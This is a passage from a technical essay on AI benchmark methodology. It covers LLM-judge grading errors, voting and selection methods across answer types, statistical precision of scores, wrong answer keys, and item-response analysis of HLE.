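Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. In 14, the problem or its answer key was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. Some cases were hard even for the mathematicians. In one, they used a group of AI models to help show that a sum in the answer key equals n(n+1)/3 rounded up to a whole number.

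This is strong evidence against Omni-Judge, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is always right. The mathematicians checked only answers from GPT-5, and only where the judges disagreed, so they could not find mistakes that both judges made. GPT-5 mini's prompt also requires it to follow the answer key, so it repeats the key's errors. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but m = 9 and n = 2 also work, since mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is divisible by 17. GPT-5 found the complete infinite family of solutions, and GPT-5 mini marked its answer wrong.

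Neither judge reliably gave credit for pointing out that a question had no answer. GPT-5 responded to 28 problems by saying that a figure they needed was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

Other LLM judges err towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such graders, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges also accept responses that contain no answer. Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Those models are older, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested an LLM grader on 473 constructed answers, including whole numbers that were off by one and correct answers in different notation, and its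 only three errors were on empty answers. A program can prevent such errors by marking empty answers wrong before they reach the judge.

All these graders are usually checked against human experts, who are slow and also disagree with each other. In the physics audit, the reviewers' overall agreement was 71%, but only three of their 56 disagreements were about whether the model's answer matched a key that both accepted. Experts are therefore more reliable at comparing an answer with a key than the 71% suggests.

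### When grader errors cancel

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The model's expected score is

$$\text{observed accuracy}=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that marks 90% of correct answers as correct (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of wrong answers as wrong (q₀ = 0.7). This judge overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any accuracy above it. Two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% would score 60% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the better model still leads. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every model and add up to more than 1, grader errors can't change the expected order.

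Grading errors can change which model ranks higher when the grader suits one model's way of writing. Suppose a symbolic grader accepts no wrong answers. Model A is right 80% of the time but often leaves its formulas unsimplified, so the grader rejects 10% of its correct answers. Model B is right 78% of the time, and the grader rejects only 2% of its correct answers. A scores 72% and B scores about 76%.

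Under PHYBench's own grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues dropped 13 faulty questions and switched to an LLM judge, the scores were 89.9% and 90.2%. The dropped questions can't explain the original gap, because even if Gemini had received full credit on all 13 and GPT-5.6-Sol none, Gemini would still have led by the equivalent of seven questions on the other 87. The models also answered again with a different prompt, which may account for part of the change, but the old grader clearly gave more credit for the way Gemini wrote its answers.

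If testers know q₁ and q₀, they can solve the equation for θ and correct the score. They usually estimate both rates from a sample of answers that people have marked. Using one sample for every model is risky because a judge can be better at marking one model's answers than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying one model's error rates to both produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

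### What a benchmark should publish

Other testers can reproduce a score only if they know the grader's exact version, its prompt or code, the numerical tolerance, and the rules for units and missing answers. Artificial Analysis publishes its extraction patterns and judge prompts, so others can spot faults in them. Marks for individual answers are just as useful, and Ansari and colleagues could not count CritPt's grader errors without them. A benchmark's maintainers could give testers these marks while keeping the answer key secret.

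Ye, Niu and colleagues recommend reporting the mix of answer types, a check of the rejected answers, and a separate count of empty, partial and badly formatted ones. The check should also cover accepted answers, since reviewing only rejections can't reveal false acceptances. Benchmark developers should report the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates for each answer type and each model, along with the number of answers checked. If people check 100 correct answers and find that the grader rejected 10, its actual false-rejection rate could easily be 5% or 16%, which is too wide a range to rank models whose scores differ by a few points.

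## Splitting one benchmark by answer type, and why the best method can change

A benchmark's overall score is an average over its answer types, so it depends partly on how many questions of each type the makers included. Suppose method A gets 50% of numerical questions and 20% of free-text questions right, while method B gets 40% and 28%. If w is the fraction of questions that are numerical, their overall scores in per cent are

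$$A(w)=20+30w\qquad\qquad B(w)=28+12w$$

| Numerical questions | Method A | Method B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 41.0% | 36.4% | A |
| 44% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Tie |
| 30% | 29.0% | 31.6% | B |

Both methods perform the same on each answer type from one row to the next. B is the better choice for someone who mostly needs answers in words, even if A ranks first on a leaderboard made up mainly of numerical questions. With separate scores for each type, readers can put their own value of w into the formulas. If one method leads on both types, it leads on every mix, provided both methods answer the same questions.

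### How wording splits a vote

Voting, also called self-consistency, is a method whose benefit can depend on the answer type. The tester samples several answers from a model and keeps the most common one, which requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Take the numerical and free-text forms of the electron question, and suppose that a model gets each one right in four of eight samples:

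| Samples | Numerical form | Free-text form |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct | 0.360 (four times) | "the first excited state"; "n = 2"; "the second level"; "the second-lowest state" |
| Two wrong | 0.600 (twice) | "the ground state" (twice) |
| Two wrong | 0.500 (twice) | "n = 3"; "the third level" |

A program that counts identical strings picks the correct answer, 0.360, for the numerical form, by four votes to two. For the free-text form, it picks a wrong answer, "the ground state", which has two votes, because each correct phrase has only one. A single sample would be right half the time on either form, so voting helps on the numerical form and hurts on the free-text form.

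Counting strings hurts the correct answer here because it has several names, while the wrong answer has one standard name. If the correct answer had the standard name and the wrong one had several, counting strings would help the correct answer. If all eight answers were worded differently, the winner would depend on the tie-breaking rule, and the vote would be little better than a single sample while using eight times the compute.

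Numerical answers can also split a vote, because 0.36, 0.360 and 32/(9π²) are different strings. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) counts votes by raw string on competition mathematics and warns that equivalent answers in different forms can divide the votes.

Multiple-choice letters avoid this problem, but voting can still make a correct answer less likely. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. This happens because voting selects the most frequent answer, even when that answer is wrong. If 30% of a model's answers to a question are correct and 40% are one particular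 wrong option, a single sample will be right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples will usually be wrong.

### Counting answers that are not identical

One remedy is to group answers by meaning before counting them. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) uses a program that converts each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The program then groups neighbouring answers and returns the most central member of the largest group. If it grouped "n = 2" with "the first excited state", which mean the same thing, the correct answer to the electron question would win by four votes to two. But it could also wrongly group "the first excited state" with "the second excited state", which differ by only one word.

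Ahmed and Elafifi tested this on three models with two to three billion parameters. On 50 mathematics problems, where they grouped only the final answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 29 points. On open-ended prompts, such as requests for ideas or explanations, quality rose by at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Nearly all of the 64 answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into one group, so there was little to choose between. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but lowered their quality by a net 0.64 points.

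Those prompts have no single correct answer, so the result may not apply to free-text questions on an expert-level benchmark. Models may disagree more often on the benchmark questions, which would create more opportunities for voting to change the answer.

Another remedy, called universal self-consistency, is to show a model all the samples and have it pick the one that agrees best with the rest. A capable model can detect that the four correct phrases agree, but the method needs an extra call with every answer in the prompt. Ahmed and Elafifi point out that small models judge their own samples poorly.

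A tester can also use a different rule for each answer type. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this to combine forecasts from up to 25 language models. It takes the most common answer for categories, the median for numbers, and the answer most similar on average to the others for sets. The similarity of two sets is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined size of the sets, so two sets of three items that share two have a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67. A vote on exact matches would treat them as different answers. For ordered lists, the similarity also takes account of the order.

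The median works well for forecasts, where a value near the middle is often a good estimate and one wild guess has little effect. It can fail on an exact calculation. In the electron example, the median of the eight numbers is 0.43, halfway between 0.360 and 0.500, which is wrong and which no sample gave. "Numerical" questions therefore include at least two kinds that need different rules. Chetlapalli and colleagues used their rules to study which models to combine, not which rule works best.

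### Voting against selection on HLE

Voting can also be compared with having a model select the best answer on its merits. Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, describe a system that answers each question in four ways. It reasons through the question once, has two copies of the model debate it, follows a plan, and generates eight candidates from which a judge picks one. The model then reads the four resulting answers with their reasoning and selects the final one. Kankariya and Arık contrast this step with a vote that only counts exact textual matches. Their HLE scores allow a comparison of voting and selection with the same number of samples:

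| Model | One answer | Vote over 8 | Vote over 16 | Judge picks from 8 | Full PoTRE system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.4% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 41.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.2% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

With eight samples, voting scores about 2 points higher than the judge for Gemini 3 Flash, but the judge scores 2 to 3 points higher for the two Pro models. A likely reason is that picking the right candidate takes some of the same ability as answering the question, so stronger models are better at it. Differences in the prompts may also have contributed.

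Kankariya and Arık ran the same methods on two other benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles whose answers are grids of coloured squares, which a program can compare exactly. PRBench Finance asks for long professional answers, which a judge scores against a checklist. For all three models, a vote over 16 samples scored higher than a single answer on ARC-AGI-2 but lower on PRBench. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, voting raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 59.2% to 80.0% and lowered the PRBench score from 0.271 to 0.242.

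Split votes explain only part of this. If no two long answers match, the vote returns a more or less arbitrary sample, which should score about the same as a single answer from the same prompt, not lower. Something else must have caused the drop on PRBench, and the prompts are one possible cause. Kankariya and Arık note that the prompts they used for the single answers, taken from earlier work, had hurt performance on ARC-AGI-2, so voting alone doesn't explain the gain there.

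The ranking of voting and the full PoTRE system also changes between these benchmarks, but only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models. PoTRE clearly beats voting on PRBench, but on ARC-AGI-2 a vote over 16 samples scores 80.0% and PoTRE scores 78.3%, a difference of two puzzles out of 120.

Kankariya and Arık give a separate score for 591 multiple-choice questions in HLE. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, PoTRE scored 65.5% on these and 58.4% on all 2,500 questions, which implies 56.2% on the other 1,909. Correcting the multiple-choice score for blind guessing among five options lowers it to 56.9%, almost the same as the score on the rest. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corrected score is 50.9%, compared with 51.2% on the rest. Guessing could therefore explain the whole gap, although the two groups of questions could also differ in difficulty.

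Kankariya and Arık compare the 65.5% with the 19.9% scored by MonoScale, a ten-agent system, and conclude that how a system reasons matters far more than how many agents it has. But MonoScale used Qwen-3 rather than a Gemini model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. A score of 19.9% is also about what random guessing would get with five options.

None of these five studies of combining answers reports, as a main finding, a reversal in the order of methods between numerical and free-text questions within one expert-level benchmark. In the PoTRE scores, the order changes between benchmarks, which differ in much more than answer format. Testers should therefore check for a reversal like the one in the opening example, but should not assume that it is common.

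### SciPredict's three answer types

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, ask models to predict the results of 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They took the experiments from papers published after March 2025 and turned off web search, so that models could not look up the results. Each answer type has its own scoring rule:

| Answer type | Share of questions | What counts as correct |
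|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | The model picks the right option, usually from three or four |
| Free-form | 32% | An LLM judge accepts the answer, using a checklist written by experts |
| Numerical | 28% | The number falls within a range set by experts |

Models generally scored highest on multiple choice, lower on free-form questions and lowest on numerical ones. Sehwag and colleagues also rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-form ones, and scores fell for nearly every model family, so the answer options account for part of the gap.

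Multiple-choice questions strongly affect the overall score because the test is so hard. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26% overall. If each multiple-choice question has one correct option out of three or four, guessing would get 25% to 33% of them right, adding 10 to 13 points to the overall score. A model that guessed on these questions and got all the others wrong would score just below the weakest of the 15.

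The ranking of free-form and numerical scores is harder to interpret because it depends on how strict each scoring rule is. One numerical question asks how quickly electric charge rearranges in a light-sensitive material. The correct answer is listed as 0.0022 seconds, give or take 0.002, so the highest accepted value is 21 times the lowest. Another asks for a ratio measured in collisions of gold nuclei. Its accepted range is 0.25 to 0.40, which the question writers estimated from a graph. Wider ranges would raise the numerical score even if the models stayed the same.

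Free-form questions can also be easier than they look. One asks what X-ray measurements will reveal about the role of palladium oxide in a chemical reaction. To meet the checklist, an answer only has to say that the oxide is not directly active as the catalyst. This is close to a yes-or-no question, so a model with no knowledge of the chemistry could guess correctly.

Gemini 3 Pro graded the free-form answers and also had the highest overall score of the models tested. When Sehwag and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.2, they found no statistically significant difference.

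### When "numerical" describes the question but not the answer

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. Its benchmark has 615 questions from 238 business school cases, with 184 labelled numerical and 431 non-numerical. The gap between the two groups was small compared with the differences among the 18 disciplines.

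The label "numerical" means something different here. In SciPredict, a numerical answer is a single number that must fall within a range. In the business benchmark, the model writes an open-ended analysis for every question, and an LLM judge checks it against a list of points from the instructor's solution. Valuing a car maker may take a lot of arithmetic, but the model can earn credit for its method and conclusions even if one figure is wrong. Both groups of business questions therefore have nearly the same answer type and the same kind of grader, so a small gap between them doesn't contradict SciPredict's results.

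Changing the scoring rule had a much larger effect. With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, GPT-5.4 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 81.6%. When an answer had to satisfy every point on the list, the scores fell to 49.6%, 47.6% and 32.0%, and the gap between first and last grew from 6.8 points to 17.6. Two benchmarks with the same question labels can therefore give quite different results if only one awards partial credit.

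### Subject, difficulty and grading

If one method does better on free-text questions, the reason may not be the free text. Questions with numerical answers tend to come from physics and mathematics, while those with answers in words include more history, languages and biology. SciPredict's results by subject show how much this could matter. These are the scores without any background information:

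| | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.1% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7% | 25.1% | 26.3% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.9% | 22.7% | 21.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Human experts | 8.8% | 23.2% | 26.0% | 20.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score almost the same overall, but Sonnet leads by 8 points in chemistry and trails by 5 in physics. If a benchmark's free-text questions were mostly about chemistry and its numerical ones mostly about physics, a split by answer type would show Sonnet ahead on free text and behind on numerical answers. A reader might then wrongly conclude that Sonnet is better at answering in words.

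How well a method works can also depend on the subject. On HLE, web search raised the accuracy of PoTRE's single line of reasoning by 14.7 points, from 40.7% to 55.4%. The method that picks from eight candidates gained only 8.8 points, so its lead shrank from 7.7 points to 1.8. Search is likely to help most with obscure facts, whose answers are often names or phrases. A method with search could therefore seem better at free-text questions when its advantage is in finding facts.

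Difficulty can change which method scores higher even when every answer is a number or formula. Farmanfarmaian gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, sets of four candidate solutions to problems from two mathematics competitions. In aggregation, the model read the candidates and wrote a new answer. Voting returned the most common of the four answers. When exactly one candidate was correct, aggregation scored 67.2% and voting 15.6%. When at least two were correct, voting scored 96.0% and aggregation 88.7%.

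The second gap could be chance, since voting did better on only ten problems and aggregation on four. If we take both gaps as measured, they work like those in the opening example. If every set had at least one correct candidate, voting would do better overall only if fewer than about 12% of the sets had exactly one correct candidate. Harder problems tend to produce fewer correct candidates. So if a benchmark's free-text questions were harder than its numerical ones, aggregation could do better on the free-text questions and worse on the numerical ones even if wording had no effect.

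The grader can create a false reversal too, because its error rates differ by answer type and by how each method words its answers.

A better experiment changes one of these things at a time. To test whether wording causes the problem, a tester can draw eight samples for each question and combine the same samples by counting identical strings, by grouping answers by meaning, and by asking a model to choose. The model, subject and difficulty stay the same. If voting does badly on free text when strings are counted but recovers when a person groups the answers by meaning, the cause is that different wordings of the same answer split the vote. If voting still does badly, the model's most common answer is probably wrong. To separate answer type from subject, the tester can compare the methods within each subject, or rewrite the same questions in another format, as Sehwag and colleagues did with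 their multiple-choice questions.

### Testing whether the order really changes

In the opening example, A leads by 10 points on numerical questions and trails by 8 on free text. The difference between these gaps, 18 points, measures the interaction, or how much the comparison of the methods depends on the answer type. To show that the comparison does depend on answer type, a tester needs to test this difference directly. A common mistake is to test each type separately and conclude that the methods behave differently because the gap is significant on only one. The gaps could be 10 and 9 points, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

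The calculation should use the results for individual questions, because both methods answer the same ones. Suppose that on numerical questions A alone is right 20% of the time and B alone 10%, while on free-text questions A alone is right 6% of the time and B alone 14%. These figures fit the scores in the example. The 95% ranges, in percentage points, are then:

| | Estimate | 100 questions per type | 1,000 questions per type |
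|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead on numerical questions | 10 | −0.6 to 20.6 | 6.7 to 13.3 |
| A's lead on free-text questions | −8 | −16.6 to 0.6 | −10.7 to −5.3 |
| Difference between the two | 18 | 4.4 to 31.6 | 13.7 to 22.3 |

With 100 questions per type, there is good evidence that the gap depends on the answer type. But there isn't enough evidence for a reversal, because each of the first two ranges includes zero. For example, A might lead on numerical questions and tie on free text. With 1,000 questions per type, both leads are clear, and therefore so is the reversal.

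If the tester had only the four percentages and treated them as results from unrelated sets of questions, the range for the difference at 100 questions per type would be about 0 to 36, so even the interaction would be in doubt. Publishing the marks for individual questions therefore makes a small benchmark more informative without adding questions.

Few expert-level benchmarks come close to the right-hand column. CritPt has 71 challenges in total, and GPQA has only multiple-choice questions. SciPredict has about 130 free-form questions and 113 numerical ones, so it is nearer to the left-hand column. HLE has about 1,900 exact-match questions, but they would first need sorting into numbers, expressions and words.

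The reversal between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is also uncertain. Their gaps in chemistry and physics differ by 13.5 points, but with about 100 questions in each subject, the margin of error is up to 16 points. SciPredict contains a similar case involving a method. When Sehwag and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 expert-written background notes, its score rose from 20.7% to 25.8% in biology and fell from 22.0% to 19.7% in physics. The fall is about two questions in a hundred, far too few to show that the notes lower scores in physics.

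An interaction without a reversal can also depend on the scale. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40% on one type of question and by 15% to 7.5% on another. A's lead is larger on the first type in percentage points (20 versus 7.5), but larger on the second as a ratio (2 versus 1.5). The odds ratio is almost the same on both, at about 2.2. A reversal doesn't depend on the scale, because A is ahead on one type and behind on the other whichever scale is used.

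### Choosing the split before seeing the results

Testers can split a benchmark by answer type, subject, difficulty, question length, whether the question includes an image, and many other features. If they try ten unrelated splits, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A paper that reports only the most striking split may therefore be reporting noise, even if it calculates the result for that split correctly.

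Bahuguna guarded against this by using 47 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions to form hypotheses. He publicly fixed his predictions and thresholds before testing them on the other 151. His main prediction, that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions, held for both models.

In his figures, voting raised Qwen's average from 34.2% to 36.9% on all 198 questions but left it at 31.8% on the other 151, so the whole gain must have come from the first 47, where the average rose from about 42% to 53%. A researcher who had stopped after those 47 could have reported, misleadingly, that voting adds 11 points on graduate-level science questions.

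Adding questions after seeing the results carries a similar risk. Farmanfarmaian planned to include a second competition if the first gave a p-value between 0.05 and 0.15, and it gave 0.109. He then used a stricter threshold to account for the second chance at a significant result. One of his main results narrowly met it, with a p-value of 0.0236 against a limit of 0.025. He set the rule for adding questions in advance, but he discloses that he worked out the correction after collecting the data.

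The least reliable way to split a benchmark is by whether one of the methods failed. Kankariya and Arık picked out 140 HLE questions on which at least one of PoTRE's four answers was correct but a wrong answer had more votes. Majority voting scores zero on these by definition. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the selection step found the correct answer on 58 of them, which they report as a net gain of 2.3 points (58 divided by 2,500).

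That figure isn't a net gain, because it leaves out the questions on which selection did worse than a vote. Their other counts show that on 151 questions the system had a correct answer among its four candidates but didn't select it. The 140 include 82 of these, so on the other 69 it rejected a correct answer that had not been outvoted. Some of the 69 were ties, which a vote might also have lost. But 69 is more than 58, so these counts don't show whether selection beats a vote over the same four answers.

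## How large a gain must be: statistics, item quality and test conditions

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions its makers could have written. A different sample would give the same model a slightly different score, because it would happen to contain more or fewer questions that the model can answer. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this chance difference. If a model makes one attempt at each of n questions and answers a share p of them correctly, then

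$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a model's score will contain its true accuracy on that kind of question about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 45% on HLE's 2,500 questions, the standard error is 1.0 point and the range is 43% to 47%. Smaller tests have wider ranges. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which 41 are private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A score of 80% on those 41 has a standard error of 6.2 points and a range of 68% to 92%. On a 40-question test, such as the hard subset of CritPt v2, a score of 50% has a standard error of 7.9 points and a range of 35% to 65%.

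Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The formula accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong answer keys, grading mistakes or differences in how testers run the models.

### More attempts or more questions

Testers often run a model several times on a small benchmark, which removes some of the uncertainty but usually not most of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original 48 Tier 4 problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so four were solved in both runs and four in only one. More runs would average out this variation, but we still wouldn't know whether the model would have done better on another 48 problems.

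The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving question i. V is the variance of these chances across questions, W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and k is the number of attempts at each question. Then

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V+W/k}{n}}$$

Repeating the test shrinks only the second term. With one attempt, V + W equals p(1 − p), which gives the simpler formula above.

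Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems, which allows a rough estimate of both terms. GPT-5 solved 85 problems (29%) in an average run and 101 in at least one of two runs. A second attempt adds a problem only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). W is the average of this probability over all problems, so it is about 16/290, or 0.055. Subtracting W from p(1 − p), which is 0.207, gives a V of about 0.152. Averaging 32 runs lowers the standard error only from 2.7 points to 2.3, while a single run on twice as many problems would lower it to 1.9.

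Repeated runs help so little here because GPT-5's results were fairly consistent. It never solved 156 of the 290 problems in 32 runs. Treating five attempts at each of 40 questions as 200 separate questions would therefore understate the standard error. At a score of 50%, it would give 3.5 points, but the correct figure would be about 7 if the model varied between runs in the same proportion as GPT-5.

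Someone who cares only about these 40 questions can ignore V, because the questions are then not a sample from a larger set. But people usually quote a CritPt score as evidence of a model's ability in physics generally, so V has to be included.

### Comparing two models question by question

Two models that take the same test get the same easy questions and the same hard ones. Much of the luck of the draw therefore affects both scores equally and cancels out when a tester compares the models on each question. Suppose model A solves 26 of 40 questions and model B solves 19. Those totals fit many patterns of results, including these two:

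| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 18 | 10 |
| Only A right | 8 | 16 |
| Only B right | 1 | 9 |
| Neither right | 13 | 5 |
| A's lead | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |
| 95% range for the lead | 4 to 31 points | −6 to 41 points |

The questions that both models solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. If b is the number that only A solves and c the number that only B solves, the standard error of A's lead is

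$$\text{SE}_{\text{lead}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error is 7.0 points for the first pattern and 12.2 for the second. Using only the two totals would give a standard error of 10.9 points and a range of −4 to 39, which is too wide to tell whether A was better.

With so few questions, an exact calculation is safer. If the models were equally good, each question that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses split 8–1 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so the first pattern is fairly good evidence for A. Twenty-five tosses split 16–9 or more unevenly 23% of the time, so the second pattern is weak evidence.

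For small gaps, the formula is close to √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that exactly one model solves. The next table uses this to estimate how large a lead must be before its 95% range excludes zero:

| Test | Standard error of one score | Lead needed on separate sets of questions | Lead needed on the same questions, if d is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, 2,500 questions, scores near 45% | 1.0 | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
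| HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions, scores near 65% | 1.5 | 4.2 points | 2.8 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 41 problems, scores near 80% | 6.2 | 17 points | 14 points |
| A 40-question test, scores near 50% | 7.9 | 22 points | 14 points |

These figures assume one attempt per question. The 20% is only an example, and the correct value depends on the two models. Calculating it requires each model's result on each question, which public leaderboards seldom publish. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes these results for HLE, and readers can look up how each system answered a given question. Scale Labs bases its HLE ranks on confidence intervals instead of raw scores. This is cautious but can miss real differences, because two models' intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison clearly favours one of them.

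### How wrong keys shrink a gain

Wrong answer keys also make improvements look smaller. If a share w of the keys is wrong, no model ever matches those keys, and the affected questions are otherwise typical, then

$$\text{observed accuracy}=(1-w)\times\text{true accuracy}$$

If 15% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, close to what HLE's makers estimated for their own test, a true rise from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 68% to 76.5%, a gain of 8.5 points instead of 10. A model that answered every question correctly would score 85%.

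The distortion is larger in error rates. In this example, the model has halved its error rate from 20% to 10%, but the benchmark shows a fall from 32% to 23.5%, a reduction of only about a quarter. At high scores, errors in the answer key cause most of the recorded mistakes. A model that scored 80% on this test would have solved 94% of the questions.

If a question's answer key is wrong and no model's answer matches it, both models in a paired comparison fail the question, so it doesn't help separate them. A 2,500-question test with 15% wrong keys therefore separates models about as well as a sound test with 2,125 questions. This modest loss helps explain why the rankings on FrontierMath hardly moved when Epoch AI corrected 42% of its problems.

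Wrong answer keys distort a comparison more if one model matches them more often than another, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers. Suppose 15% of the keys are wrong, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% never matches a wrong key, while one with 87% matches a fifth of them. The more accurate model scores 76.5% and the other about 77%.

Even one or two faulty questions matter on a small test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. For one, the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and from GPT-5.2 at several settings. The other had a faulty problem statement, and after it was corrected, only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro benefited from both fixes, and two problems out of 48 account for about 4 percentage points. Epoch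 AI also found a misprint in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed (281718171540) but were marked wrong.

### Where HLE's scores are precise

The standard error treats all questions alike, but some questions separate strong models from weak ones much better than others. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) studied this in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, using methods from psychometrics, the statistics of human exams. They gave 37 models the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions in HLE. The main analysis excludes eight models that gave too few usable responses and 85 questions that none of the other 29 ever answered correctly, leaving 29 models and 428 questions.

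They used a two-parameter logistic model, which assumes that one number, θ, describes each AI model's ability. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability (θ) equals the question's difficulty (b) has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination (a) sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a question with the median values in the study (a = 1.49 and b = 0.41), a model with θ = 0 has a 35% chance and one with θ = 1 has a 71% chance. If a were zero, every model would have the same chance, so the question would be useless for comparing them.

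HLE sorts its questions into eight subject groups, and leaderboards sometimes report a score for each. Sharma and colleagues tested whether those scores measure different abilities. If they did, models should show similar patterns of success and failure on questions from the same subject. But the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns, well within the range that chance produced in simulated data with a single ability (3.1% on average). The same test detected separate subject abilities in at least 79% of simulations when their correlation was 0.8 or lower, but in only about a third when it was 0.9, so it could have missed small differences between subjects.

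A different check did find some variation by subject. When the researchers ranked the models separately in each subject, the typical correlation between two subjects' rankings was 0.43. If the questions measured a single ability, the correlation would be about 0.68, and fewer than 1% of the simulations produced a figure as low as 0.43. The multiple-choice questions therefore measure mostly one general ability, but results also depend somewhat on the subject. The analysis included only 26 physics and 22 chemistry questions, so a model's lead in either subject is poor evidence of a special strength.

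The study also estimated how precisely the questions measure models at each level of ability. Each question contributes an amount of information equal to

$$a^2P(1-P)$$

and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. A question contributes most when the model has an even chance of solving it, and almost nothing when success or failure is nearly certain. The total for HLE's questions peaked at θ = −0.35. The middle 80% of the models had abilities between −1.14 and −0.26, so the questions suited most of them well. Precision fell sharply above θ = 0, where only the two or three strongest models were, with Claude Opus 4.7 at the top.

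This is surprising, because the models averaged only 17% on the 428 questions and should have had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps many of the harder questions have low discrimination, meaning that success on them depends little on general ability. Questions that test obscure facts or have wrong answer keys would produce that pattern. Excluding the 85 questions that no model solved may also have made the test look less precise at high ability levels than it is, since stronger models could solve some of them.

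Other details of the method also make the exact figures doubtful. Twenty-nine models are few for estimating two numbers per question, and the peak moved when the researchers restarted the calculation from different random values. The formula has no term for guessing, so it implies that a very weak model almost never gets a multiple-choice question right. An average of 17% is about what blind guessing among six options would produce. The researchers also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning models' responses. The direction of the result stayed the same across restarts, but the analysis covers only a fifth of HLE and none of the models that now lead it.

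### Tools, tokens and effort

Even with enough sound questions, a gain in accuracy may come from a change in how testers ran the model. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Claude Fable 5 at 63.8% on HLE with tools. Artificial Analysis had measured 55.5% for the same model on the questions without images. The 8-point gap is more than twice what chance could explain. Tools probably account for much of it, though the two figures also come from different sets of questions.

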